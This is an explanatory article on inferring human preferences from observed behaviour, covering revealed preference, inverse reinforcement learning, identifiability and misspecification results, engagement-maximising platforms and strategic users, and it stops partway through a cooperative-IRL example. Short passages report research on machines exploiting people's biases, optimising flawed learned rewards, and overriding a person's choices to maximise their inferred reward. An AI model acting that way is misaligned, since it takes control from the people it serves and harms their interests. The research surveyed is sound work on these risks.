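# Learning human preferences from passively observed behaviour

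## Inferring preferences from behaviour: terms and the basic problem

Learning preferences from passively observed behaviour means inferring what people want by looking at records of what they do, without asking them. These records may include the routes people drive, the chatbot answers they copy, the text they edit or the pages they read. A machine-learning system can use them as a training signal in place of ratings. Economists and social scientists worked on this kind of inference long before computer scientists did.

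Suppose a driver has two roads to work. The main road takes twenty-five minutes and the river road takes thirty-three, but on most days the driver takes the river road. An observer who has only the car's location log will probably conclude that the driver likes the view enough to accept eight extra minutes. That may be right, but the log would look the same if the driver disliked lorries, dropped a child at school on the way, or had once met roadworks on the main road and had usually avoided it since. These explanations all fit the commute, but they have different implications for almost everything else. In an unfamiliar town, for example, a driver who loves rivers and a driver who fears lorries should get different directions. The log also doesn't show why the driver sometimes takes the main road. The driver may have been late on those days, the preference may be weak, or those trips may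 have been mistakes.

Now suppose the driver learns that the navigation app uses the log to choose its future suggestions. A driver who wants the river road at the top of the list might take it even on a morning when the main road would suit better. Another, who wants to keep a weekly clinic visit out of the log, might park two streets away. An observer who still interprets the log as before will now misjudge the driver's preferences for a new reason, because the driver's choices depend partly on how the driver expects the app to use them.

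### Terms

A preference is what a person would choose or value among a set of options. Behaviour is what an observer can see the person do. Behaviour may not match preferences when people are hurried, misinformed, short of options or acting for somebody else's sake, so any method that infers preferences from behaviour needs an assumption about how they are related. A common choice is the noisily rational model, in which people pick better options more often than worse ones, but not always. If someone usually walks to work by the river, the model treats an occasional day on the main road as noise that does not contradict a preference for the river.

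Machines need preferences in numerical form. A reward function is a rule that gives each outcome or action a number. For the driver, it might subtract one point per minute of travel and add some points for scenery. If scenery explains the detour, and the driver chose well, the view is worth at least eight points. The term "reward model" is narrower and refers to a trained model that predicts how much people would approve of an output, such as a chatbot's answer. Reward models are central to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of tuning language models. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) describes how human raters compare two answers to the same prompt, a model learns to predict their verdicts, and developers tune the language model using those predictions.

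The raters' verdicts are explicit feedback: judgements that a person gives on purpose, such as a rating, a ranking or a thumbs-up. Implicit feedback is behaviour with another purpose that somebody reads as a sign of approval or disapproval, such as copying an answer or rephrasing a question. Microsoft's design guideline *Encourage explicit feedback on individual system outputs* similarly defines explicit feedback as what the user intentionally provides so that the system can improve. Some cases are harder to classify. A user who types "no, I meant the other file" is correcting the chatbot, but to get the file rather than to grade the answer. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), which trains language models on real conversations, treats such follow-up messages as implicit feedback.

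Passive observation means recording what people do as they go about their own activities, without asking them questions or setting them tasks. Implicit feedback often comes from passive observation, but it can also be collected while people do a set task. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded the mouse movements and approximate gaze of 59 people as they read chatbot answers. These signals are implicit, but the observation was not passive. The readers were paid crowdworkers who agreed to the recording, calibrated a webcam, picked topics from a list, asked at least three questions about each, and scored or compared the answers.

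Each alternative to passive observation provides information that a log cannot. A rating can cover an option the person would never have picked. An interviewer can ask the driver why they chose a road, and can ask about roads that do not exist yet, although the driver may give a flattering answer or not know the real reason. In a commissioned demonstration, the researcher chooses the situation and asks the driver to show how the trip should go, but the driver is then driving to show the researcher something. A passive observer sees driving that served the driver's own ends, but cannot choose the situations. If the pretty road is always the slow one, the log will never show how the driver would choose if the pretty road were also fast.

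### Origins

In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed studying consumers through their choices, without measuring satisfaction directly, an approach that became known as revealed preference. A shopper who buys one basket of goods when they could have bought another instead reveals a preference for the first. To be consistent, the shopper must not buy the second basket on another day when the first is still affordable.

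Critics of revealed preference theory raised objections that also apply to software logs. An analyst seldom knows which alternatives a buyer considered; someone who buys an orange may have weighed it against an apple, a newspaper or nothing. Tastes also change, so a person whose choices differ between March and June may be reasonable in both months. Amartya Sen and others made a more basic objection. If "preference" just means whatever a person chose, then the claim that people choose what they prefer cannot be false, and the theory cannot describe a mistaken choice. Treating preference and behaviour as separate concepts answers this objection, but it requires an account of how the two are connected.

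Social scientists turned to recorded behaviour for a different reason. Eugene Webb and colleagues argued in *Unobtrusive Measures* (1966) that interviews and questionnaires can alter what they measure, and they collected ways of studying people through traces left for other reasons. For example, worn floor tiles in front of a museum exhibit show where visitors like to stand, and visitors don't choose where to stand to please a researcher.

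In 1998 the computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem in the form that AI researchers now use. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function and a program learns behaviour that scores well on it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Russell published algorithms for this in 2000, and they had to deal with the fact that many different reward functions can explain the same behaviour.

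### Why alignment researchers want the signal

To make AI systems act as people want, alignment researchers need evidence of what people want. Comparisons by hired raters cost money, and the raters mostly judge answers to questions they did not ask. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that ordinary use produces evidence at no extra labelling cost. This evidence also comes from people who needed the answer.

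Such feedback is also plentiful. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, searched two public collections of chatbot conversations for messages in which users reacted to the previous answer. They found such messages in 454 of the first 1,000 multi-turn conversations in one collection and 485 of the first 1,000 in the other. The share of all conversations must be lower, because these samples exclude conversations that ended after a single answer and so contain no written reaction to it.

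Ratings are scarcer, though it is hard to say how scarce. Chang and colleagues write that only 1–3% of users give feedback such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, citing *DRIFT* by Wang, Li and colleagues (2025). Neither paper offers a count, so the figure deserves little weight. The only citation in the *DRIFT* sentence is attached to the remark that most users are passive consumers, not to the number. It refers to a May 2024 blog post by Tuomas Lounamaa on the website of Nebuly, a company that helps firms gather user feedback on products built on language models. The announcement of a later Nebuly talk, AI Accelerator Institute's *How to build your own LLM user feedback loop with Nebuly* (2025), puts the share at less than 1% and gives no method. Nebuly's business gives it an interest in low numbers.

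Measured rating rates vary widely between products. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports thumbs ratings on about 200 turns in Cider Chat, a coding assistant, which was 0.6% of turns but 2% of conversations. Its totals imply about 350 users, so if each of the roughly 120 rated conversations came from a different person, about a third of users rated something at least once. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports ratings in a much higher share of conversations with a public chatbot, 19%, and from 31% of users. The evidence that few answers get ratings is therefore much better than the evidence that few users ever rate.

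Asking users directly what they prefer has limits. *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation* (2018) describes a chatbot competition in which the system ended each conversation by asking how much the user would like to speak with the bot again, on a scale of 1 to 5. Fewer than half of the conversations got a score, and each score covered the whole conversation. Asking more often may make users less satisfied; Chang and colleagues cite a 2018 field experiment by Zhao and colleagues as evidence of this.

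The people who do rate responses are probably not typical either. Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 and found that frequent users, especially daily users, were more likely to use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, although the association was weak. The 78 respondents who explained why they had not used any of the interface's feedback features most often said they did not know the option existed. The survey cannot be used to estimate how common rating is, because the researchers set out to recruit people who had submitted feedback and the number of ChatGPT users who do so is not public.

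Implicit feedback is still hard to interpret. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* gives the example of a user who is satisfied with an answer but does not copy it, so a missing copy does not prove dislike. The interpretation depends on the propensity, which is the probability that a satisfied user shows the behaviour. If six in ten satisfied users copy a block of code but only one in twenty copies a piece of advice, a system that counts copies will rank code far above advice even if users like both equally.

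Page layout can also matter. Chang and colleagues found that mouse movements followed readers' gaze closely on longer answers, which required scrolling, but only weakly on short ones. A behaviour that seems to signal approval may also be unrelated to it. In the data from the chatbot competition, conversation length showed no relationship with the user's score, so it would have been a mistake to treat long conversations as a sign of satisfaction.

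### How the measured behaviour can change

The discussion so far assumes that the person behaves the same way with or without the observer. The example of the knowing driver showed that this assumption can be false. Three easily confused mechanisms can make it false: reactivity, strategic adaptation and learner influence.

Reactivity is a change in behaviour caused by a person's awareness of being observed. For example, an office worker who normally eats crisps at four o'clock might take an apple instead when a colleague sits down at the next desk, even though the colleague will do nothing with the information. Reactivity is popularly called the Hawthorne effect, after the Hawthorne studies of factory workers, though researchers dispute how much those studies showed.

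Strategic adaptation is a change in behaviour meant to affect what a learning system infers and does later. For example, a parent about to play nursery rhymes for a toddler first switches the music service to its private mode, to keep them out of next week's recommendations. The parent is not embarrassed, and would not bother if the service erased its listening history every night. The worker with the apple, however, might behave the same way even in front of a colleague who would soon forget it.

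Learner influence is a change in people's choices or preferences caused by the learning system's own outputs. For example, a video service puts baking programmes at the top of the screen, and a viewer watches a few because they are there. At first this changes only the viewer's choices, but over time the viewer comes to like baking. The viewing record then accurately reflects a preference that the service helped create. This can happen even if the viewer does not know that their viewing is recorded.

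Unobtrusive recording, which Webb and colleagues favoured, counters reactivity because people cannot respond to an observer they are unaware of. It also removes most strategic adaptation while people stay unaware, but they may soon realise they are being recorded if recommendations closely follow last week's behaviour. Secret recording also raises ethical concerns, and Chang and colleagues warn that work like theirs could encourage companies to track mouse and eye movements without consent.

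Learner influence can occur even when the person does not know they are being observed. Suppose the driver does not know about the location log, and roadworks force them onto the river road for a month. The app infers that the driver likes the river and lists that route first. When the roadworks end, the driver, who usually accepts the top suggestion, keeps taking the river road, and each trip strengthens the app's inference. After a year the driver may even have grown fond of the view. A researcher who only kept the log would not have influenced the driver, but a navigation app keeps the log to make suggestions.

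## Theory: what observed behaviour can and cannot reveal

### The noisily rational model

The noisily rational model links rewards to choices with a short formula, which economists call a logit model and AI researchers call Boltzmann rationality:

P(a) ∝ exp(βR(a))

Here *a* is one of the available options, R(a) is its reward to the person, and P(a) is the probability that the person picks it. The function exp raises the constant e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so P(a) equals exp(βR(a)) divided by the sum of the exp values for all the options. The number β sets how closely choices follow rewards. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and at a very high β they nearly always pick the option with the highest reward.

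With two options, the formula implies that β times the difference in reward equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. Suppose the driver takes the scenic river road on 70 of 100 trips. Then β times the reward difference is ln(70/30), or about 0.85. The trip data determine only this product. They are consistent with β = 1 and a reward difference of 0.85, but also with β = 5 and a difference of 0.17, which would describe a driver who chooses more carefully but cares less about the river. Another possibility is β = −1 and a difference of −0.85, which would describe a driver who prefers the main road but systematically chooses the option they like less.

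With 100 trips, the 95% interval for the product is roughly 0.42 to 1.27. With 10,000 trips in the same proportion, the interval would shrink to about 0.80 to 0.89, but all three explanations would fit as well as before. This is a problem of identifiability, meaning that more data of the same kind cannot show which explanation is correct.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. The driver prefers the river road whether β is 1 or 5, so a navigation app can recommend it in either case. The strength of the preference matters when the app has to weigh one person's preferences against another's, such as when a couple shares the car. A careless chooser with a strong preference can leave the same logs as a careful chooser with a mild one, so the app may not be able to tell whose preference is stronger.

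Logs can also reveal trade-offs quite well. Suppose that on some days the river road takes twelve extra minutes instead of eight, and that on those days the driver splits evenly between the two roads. The rewards must then be equal, so the scenery is worth twelve minutes of driving for any β other than zero. If β is negative, though, the driver enjoys the extra minutes and dislikes the view. The log gives the exchange rate between time and scenery but not which of the two the driver wants. Researchers normally assume that β is positive, which is sensible, but the assumption doesn't come from the log.

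### From single choices to whole routes

An early turn on a commute can matter mainly because of the roads it leads to. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) extended the exponential rule to whole routes. It described each route by features such as the miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. A route's reward is the weighted sum of these features, and the route's probability is proportional to exp(reward).

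To find the weights, an algorithm starts with a guess, predicts which roads drivers with those weights would use, and compares the prediction with the record. If real drivers cover six miles of motorway on an average trip and the prediction is four, the algorithm raises the weight on motorways. It repeats this process until the predicted totals match the recorded ones.

The method is called "maximum entropy" because it uses the most spread-out of the many probability distributions over routes that would reproduce the recorded totals, which adds no preference between routes beyond what is needed to match those totals. This determines how to predict routes, but it doesn't prove that the fitted weights are the driver's own. Ziebart and colleagues point out that a reward function of all zeros makes any behaviour optimal.

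Their data came from GPS recordings of 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh over twelve weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. They cut the recordings into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% as too short, circular or noisy. They fitted the weights on a fifth of the remainder and tested them on the other 7,403 trips, giving the model each trip's start and destination. On average, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one, compared with 72.4% for a simple fastest-route prediction and 77.7% for the best rival IRL method. The weights also gave exchange rates of the kind described above. For example, drivers behaved as if each extra road segment were as bad as 1.4 more seconds of driving.

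This was a test of prediction, and a passenger's instructions or a dispatcher's rules would help predict a taxi's route just as well as the driver's tastes would. Accurate prediction is enough for some purposes. If the driver's reward is a weighted sum of the recorded features, a machine that matches the driver's feature totals earns the same reward, even if its weights are wrong. Ziebart and colleagues suggested that passive observation of a single user could personalise route recommendations, and engineers later used IRL at much larger scale in Google Maps. Wrong weights do more harm when the machine has to act in situations the driver never faced.

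The preferences that a record seems to reveal also depend on the choice of model. Ziebart and colleagues describe three equally good paths from A to B, two of which share their first stretch and then fork. Their model applies the exponential rule to whole routes, so each path has a probability of one third. If the rule is applied at each junction instead, the separate path has a probability of one half and the forked paths a quarter each. Suppose a traveller uses all three equally often. Under the whole-route model, we would infer that the traveller is indifferent between them. Under the junction model with β = 1, we would infer that the traveller finds the separate path worse by ln 2, or about 0.69.

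Economists face the same ambiguity in models of choices made over time. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a condition from van der Laan and colleagues that would identify the rewards exactly. The analyst must know a way of behaving whose expected reward is zero in every situation. That knowledge would fix the scale of the rewards, but it has to come from somewhere other than the choices under study.

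### Why behaviour alone does not fix preferences

The discussion so far has assumed that the observer knows the form of the choice model but not its parameters. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer can infer without knowing how rational the person is. They split a person into a reward function and a "planner", which turns the rewards into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. To make the observer's task as easy as possible, they assumed that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

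Without assumptions about the planner, observed behaviour cannot rule out any reward function, because for any reward function one can define a planner that ignores it and simply produces that behaviour. Whatever an assistant does based on its inferences, some reward function that it cannot rule out makes its regret (its shortfall from the best it could have done) at least half of the largest regret possible.

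Other ambiguities in IRL are less troublesome. Adding ten points to the reward for every road doesn't change which one a driver chooses, so an observer doesn't need to know about the extra points. An observer who doesn't know how a driver weighs scenery against tolls can learn about this by watching the driver on toll roads. But watching people in more settings may not resolve uncertainty about their rationality, because a strange enough planner can also explain what they do there.

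Scientists routinely face many theories that fit the same data, and they favour the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether that would help here. They measured the complexity of a planner and reward together by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. No pair can be much shorter than a program for the behaviour itself, because applying the planner to the reward yields the behaviour. Several absurd pairs come close to this minimum:

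- The person wants nothing, and the planner just lists what they do.
- The person gets a point for doing exactly what they do, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person loses a point for doing exactly what they do, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Any sensible explanation of behaviour also has an opposite that fits equally well. Given a planner and reward that most people would accept as a description of the driver, we can reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner reverse the signs again before it acts. The behaviour stays the same and the program is barely longer, but the driver is now described as hating everything they seemed to like. This is the same reversal as in the β = −1 case, without the logit formula.

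The argument depends on the programming language used to measure program length, because someone could rig a language so that the sensible explanation had the shortest code. The results therefore require a language in which basic operations such as reversing a sign are short, which is a mild condition. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible explanation is considerably longer than the absurd ones. They support this with evidence that human irrationality is intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the planner would have to include such details. Even if the conjecture is wrong, the mirror image is still about as simple as the sensible explanation, so an observer cannot use simplicity alone to determine whether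 the driver likes the river.

### Explicit assumptions and models of known errors

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that inferring preferences requires normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about which rewards are plausible and what counts as a mistake. An observer cannot deduce these from behaviour alone. They don't conclude that this makes inference hopeless. People make such assumptions about one another all the time and often agree. For example, when a man pulls at a door marked "push", most people assume that he wants to go in and has made a mistake.

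Their poker example shows how easily such assumptions go unnoticed. Alice calls Bob's bet with a very strong hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have taken his confident play as a sign that he holds the winning cards. Watching her play a hand in which she already knew Bob's cards would help only if the observer assumed that she plays sensibly when she knows the cards, which is an assumption about her planner.

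The theorem rules out inferring preferences without assumptions, which hardly anyone tries, since every working system makes some. In practice, it means somebody is responsible for choosing those assumptions. Suppose one developer of a food delivery app regards late-night orders as lapses, and another regards them as treats. They will infer different preferences from the same log, and collecting more orders won't show which developer is right.

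One way to make assumptions explicit is to build known human errors into the planner. An important example is inconsistent discounting, where a person's ranking of two plans changes merely because time passes. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates this with a gym membership. Buying the membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and enjoying the benefits one step later has a reward of 30. The person discounts hyperbolically, so a reward one step away counts for half its value and a reward two steps away counts for a third. Before joining, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person buys the membership. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person goes home.

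If an observer assumes consistent planning and sees someone pay for a membership and then leave, they might conclude that the person enjoys owning memberships. Exponential discounting, in which each further step of delay multiplies a reward's value by the same fraction, is the only kind that never produces such reversals of plan. Most IRL research assumes it, although behavioural research suggests that hyperbolic discounting describes people better.

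Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), inferred preferences by modelling people as planners who can have false beliefs and discount the future inconsistently. In one simulation, a walker on the way to a vegetarian café passes close to a doughnut shop, gives in and buys doughnuts, although another branch of the shop was nearer the starting point. A noisily rational walker who wanted doughnuts would probably have gone to the nearer branch, so the route suggests that the walker set out for the café and was tempted on the way. Similarly, someone who walks to a noodle bar without knowing it is closed probably wanted noodles, even if they then eat something else. People who were shown the same kinds of behaviour also explained it by temptation and false beliefs.

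A better planner helps to explain such choices, but it may not be enough to determine the person's preferences. Skalse and Abate prove that behaviour based on non-exponential discounting generally does not contain enough information for IRL to identify the correct optimal policy, the rule for acting that would serve the person best. This holds even if the observer models the discounting correctly. Part of the difficulty is defining "best". The gym member wanted to exercise when buying the membership and wants to go home now, and the researcher must decide which of these preferences counts, or how to combine them.

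A planner can also include errors that come from inexperience. A driver new to a city may take a slow road for weeks before finding a better one, so the early trips are weak evidence of what the driver likes. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) model a person who is still learning to act well while a machine watches. They prove guarantees for some inference methods and show that in other cases no guarantee is possible. The guarantees depend on how the person learns. In one version of the model, the person's average shortfall from the best fixed strategy shrinks towards zero, and in the other, their behaviour settles into the noisily rational pattern.

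### What happens when the choice model is wrong

No planner will describe a real person exactly, so it matters how much a small error in the planner distorts the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this mathematically for the standard models, including noisy rationality. They call a model robust to an error if the inferred reward function still correctly ranks the possible ways of behaving, or at least still identifies the best ones.

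Under the noisily rational model, assuming the wrong β does not change the inferred ranking, provided that the true and assumed values are both positive. If the true value is 5 and the observer assumes 1, every inferred difference comes out five times too large, but the order stays the same, as in the driver example. If the observer only needs to know which actions are best, the model tolerates many more errors, because it is enough that the person never rules out any action and takes the best ones most often. The older assumption that people always choose optimally does not tolerate any error.

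The results are much worse for the discount rate, which sets how much the person cares about later rewards. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies identically. They show that an error in the assumed discount rate, however small, can put the inferred reward function at least 0.5 away from the true one, a distance at which the two are nearly unrelated. Small errors in the observer's model of what actions lead to, such as which roads a closure would block, can have the same effect.

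A slight error in how much a machine discounts future rewards can have a large effect. Suppose a reward function includes 90 points for arriving at a café and a loss of 100 points one step later, on leaving. To a person who values the next step at 0.9 of the present one, the loss is worth −90 on arrival, so the two terms cancel. They have no effect on the person's behaviour, and an observer cannot tell whether they are there. For a machine that values the next step at 0.95 of the present one, the loss is worth −95, which leaves a net penalty of 5 for visiting the café. If the terms were a hundred times larger, they would still cancel for the person, but the machine's penalty would be 500.

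The same reasoning limits the transfer of a learned reward function to new settings. Skalse and Abate find that the ambiguity left by the standard models is harmless when a machine uses the reward function in the environment where it was learned. If the consequences of actions or the discount rate differ even slightly, this is no longer guaranteed. A reward function fitted to the driver's behaviour in one town could lead a machine to choose the right roads there but the wrong ones after the road network changes.

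These worst-case results prove that bad cases exist but don't measure how common they are. A reward function with thousands of points that cancel at a café door is unlikely to describe anyone. Skalse and Abate examine ways of restricting the reward functions and report that most of their analysis still holds, but they leave experiments on real misspecification to future work. They cite more encouraging experimental evidence from Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), who found that wrong models of human choice can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that improving the model reduces those errors.

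Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) show in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a learned reward function can have a low error on its training data and still lead to bad behaviour when a machine acts on it. A machine that searches for high-reward actions will often leave the situations that its data cover. For example, a log of commutes may support accurate predictions about commuting but contain almost nothing about how the driver would want to travel with a sick child.

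### When impulse hides what people want on reflection

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, models how people can spend more time on an online service without valuing it more, contrary to a common assumption. The user has an impulsive side that responds to the pull of the next item and a reflective side that compares that item with other uses of the time. The platform wants to maximise the user's benefit but observes only engagement, meaning measured use of the service.

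As a simplified example, suppose the first video in a session is worth 3 points to the user on reflection, and each later one subtracts 1 point because the user would rather be doing something else. After each video, the user impulsively watches another with probability *p*. If *p* is 0.5, the average session has two videos and a net value of 2 points. If the platform makes its videos more tempting and *p* rises to 0.7, the average session grows to 3.3 videos, but its value falls to about 0.7 points. At 0.8, the user would watch five videos on average and lose 1 point. A user who foresees this stops opening the app, so engagement drops to zero.

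The platform's figures only improve until the user quits. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* derives the same pattern in its full model, where changes steadily raise engagement until users abruptly go "cold turkey". It also finds that more engagement sometimes makes users happier, depending on how the platform changes its content. If later videos became worth watching, sessions might lengthen just as much. The platform could not distinguish the two cases from session lengths alone and would have to know more about its users or its content.

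Some behaviour probably reflects considered wishes better than other behaviour. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models a user whose reflective side decides whether to start on an item and whose impulsive side decides how long to continue. For example, a listener might want calm music while working but get drawn into something livelier whenever it comes on. In this model, the decision to start a track reveals something about the considered wish, unlike the listening time that follows. A service that maximises total listening time will still favour lively music unless the listener declines it often enough. If the listener accepts every calm track but plays lively ones for three times as long, calm tracks yield more listening time only when the listener accepts fewer than one in three lively tracks.

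### Preferences implicit in the state of the world

Sometimes only the results of behaviour can be observed. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), Rohin Shah and colleagues proposed that a robot could learn about people's preferences from the state of a room. In their main example, a robot is instructed to reach a door, and a vase stands on the shortest path. The instructions don't mention the vase, but it is intact even though people have been using the room, which suggests that they took care not to break it.

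An intact vase is stronger evidence that people care about it if they had more chances to break it. Suppose people who don't care about the vase have a one in five chance of breaking it each time they cross the room, and people who do care have a one in a hundred chance. After one crossing, an intact vase is only slightly more likely if people care (99% against 80%). After ten crossings, the figures are about 90% and 11%, so an intact vase is good evidence of care. A vase that nobody could have reached gives the robot no evidence, because it would be intact either way.

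Shah and colleagues turned this into an algorithm that models what people might have done before the robot arrived. For each candidate reward function, it calculates the probability that noisily rational people with those rewards would have left the room in its present state. It then adjusts the rewards to make that state more likely. The method is closely related to maximum-entropy IRL, but it is given only the final state, so it must average over the possible sequences of actions that led there.

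"Preferences Implicit in the State of the World" tested its algorithm in small simulated grid worlds. A robot that followed only its stated instructions walked through a vase, while a robot that also used the inferred rewards went around it. In another world, the robot inferred from a basket of collected apples that people wanted apples gathered, and it continued the work without being instructed to. When the vase was somewhere the simulated person could not have reached, the robot learned nothing about it and broke it.

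The simulations left out much of what would make the problem hard in a real house. The researchers supplied the features that might matter, such as whether a vase is broken, a correct model of how actions change the world, and an estimate of how long the person had been acting. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) later replaced some of this knowledge with learned models, in simulations of moving robots.

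The state of a room reflects what people could do as well as what they wanted. A tenant's flat may be cold because heating is expensive, and its ugly curtains may still be up because the landlord forbids changing them. A robot that assumed the tenant wanted the flat this way would keep it cold and protect the curtains. To avoid this, the robot would have to model the tenant's budget and lease, which it cannot see in the room.

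### Are preferences the wrong target?

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), object to the goal of aligning AI with human preferences. They argue that people are not well described as maximising a reward function, even noisily, and that rationality doesn't require them to. They also argue that preferences leave out much of the meaning of human values, and that people may hold values they cannot put on a single scale. They propose that AI systems should instead follow standards appropriate to their social roles, such as assistant, and that the people affected should agree on those standards.

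Suppose a woman cannot decide between a career in music and one in medicine. If she were merely indifferent, a small pay rise in medicine would lead her to choose it. Often it doesn't, which suggests that she finds the careers hard to compare rather than equally good. The noisily rational model cannot represent this, because it places all options on a single scale. If logs show that people like her divide evenly between the careers both before and after the pay rise, an observer using the model will infer that the careers are equally good and that money hardly matters to such people. The second inference may be badly wrong.

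The objection is weaker against the use of behaviour as evidence. A good human assistant follows professional standards, which include finding out what the client wants, partly by noticing what the client does. Someone can also prefer the river road to the main road without having a numerical value for every possible life. But the objection does undermine the step from fitting a reward function to building a machine that maximises it in every situation. Skalse and Abate's results on transfer give a separate reason to distrust that step, one that applies even to people whose values do fit on one scale.

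### Does learning human error create a power to exploit it?

Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman raise a different worry in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022). To infer preferences from imperfect behaviour, a system has to learn what mistakes people make, and it can use that knowledge to get things from them without giving anything of value in return. Armstrong and Gorman built a model recommendation system and varied what it knew about people's values, biases and behaviour. They concluded that knowledge of people's irrationalities is more dangerous than knowledge of their values, and that it would be better for a system to learn values directly than to learn biases and deduce values from behaviour.

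In the doughnut example, an assistant could use a planner that represents the purchase as a lapse to suggest a route that avoids the shop, but the shop could use the same planner to time its advertisements for when the walker is close. Armstrong and Mindermann show in an appendix that even a machine trying to maximise an imperfectly rational person's reward can expect to gain by overriding the person's choices, unless its designers give weight to the person's control over their own life.

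But a system can exploit a weakness without modelling it. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, a platform that tries out changes and keeps those that lengthen sessions will tend to increase temptation, even if nobody who runs it has thought about impulsive behaviour. Preventing such a platform from modelling human error would not protect its users, and the same restriction would leave a better-intentioned platform without the means to detect the problem. The objection is therefore stronger as an argument about what a system maximises and who controls what it has learned than as an argument against modelling error.

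Armstrong and Gorman's alternative, learning values directly, usually means asking people, which gives up the advantages of passive observation. Their simulation doesn't measure that loss, and because its users and their biases are invented, it can't show how large the danger would be with real users.

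## Theory: how learning from people changes what they do

Inverse reinforcement learning usually models a person who acts as if nobody were learning from the record, which leaves out strategic adaptation.

### Users who plan for the next recommendation

*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) models a user and a platform that interact repeatedly. At each step the platform recommends an item, such as a song, and the user responds, for example by listening for 50 seconds and pressing "like". The user's payoff depends on the item and the response. The user also has a belief about how the algorithm uses past responses to determine the next recommendation.

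A user with a naive policy chooses whichever response has the highest payoff now. A user with a strategic policy chooses responses that maximise the expected total payoff over all the steps, given what the user believes about the algorithm. If there is only one step, the two policies are the same.

Suppose a cat video is worth 1 point to a user now. The user believes that watching it will fill the feed with cats, so that the next three recommendations will be worth 0.2 points each instead of 0.8. Watching yields 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6 points, and skipping yields 3 × 0.8 = 2.4. A naive user watches but a strategic user skips, so a learner that treats skipping as a sign of dislike gets the strategic user's taste wrong. If only one more recommendation were to follow, the strategic user would watch too, because watching would yield 1.2 points and skipping only 0.8.

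A longer log does not correct this error. If the strategic user is noisily rational with β = 1, they watch such videos about 31% of the time, because skipping is better by 0.8 points overall. A learner that assumes naive behaviour will infer from that rate that the immediate value of watching is 0.8 points lower than that of skipping, when it is actually 1 point higher.

The user's belief may also be false. If the platform ignores what people watch, the user gives up a point and gains nothing, but the log looks the same. Two users with identical tastes can also leave different logs because their beliefs differ. One who thinks the algorithm counts viewing time will stop the cat video early, while one who thinks it counts only likes will watch to the end without pressing the like button.

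Pressing "like" may add nothing to the enjoyment of a song, so a naive user has no particular reason to do it. In this model, people use such buttons mainly to influence future recommendations. They can do this honestly, but it means that explicit feedback is also open to strategic adaptation.

The user who strategically skips the cat video has consistent preferences and is planning ahead, unlike the users Kleinberg and colleagues modelled, whose impulses conflict with their reflection. Cen and colleagues point out that strategic behaviour should depend on the user's beliefs about the algorithm and on how many recommendations are still to come, while naive behaviour should depend on neither. They tested these predictions in an experiment with a music player.

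A platform could try to correct for strategic behaviour by inferring the video's immediate value from the skip. It would have to know what the user believes and how far ahead the user plans, and the log contains neither. Users who found out about the correction might then change their behaviour again.

### When people try to teach

People can also adapt their behaviour to help a machine learn. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a human and a robot. Both players receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the reward function. The human therefore has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, even though neither is rewarded separately for doing so.

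In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the human has no reason to teach the robot. Someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible while a robot watches doesn't teach it much. A person who wanted the robot to learn might also show it where the spare coffee is and what to do when somebody leaves the pot on the hotplate.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. The human first makes two items. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot starts with a uniform prior over θ between 0 and 1.

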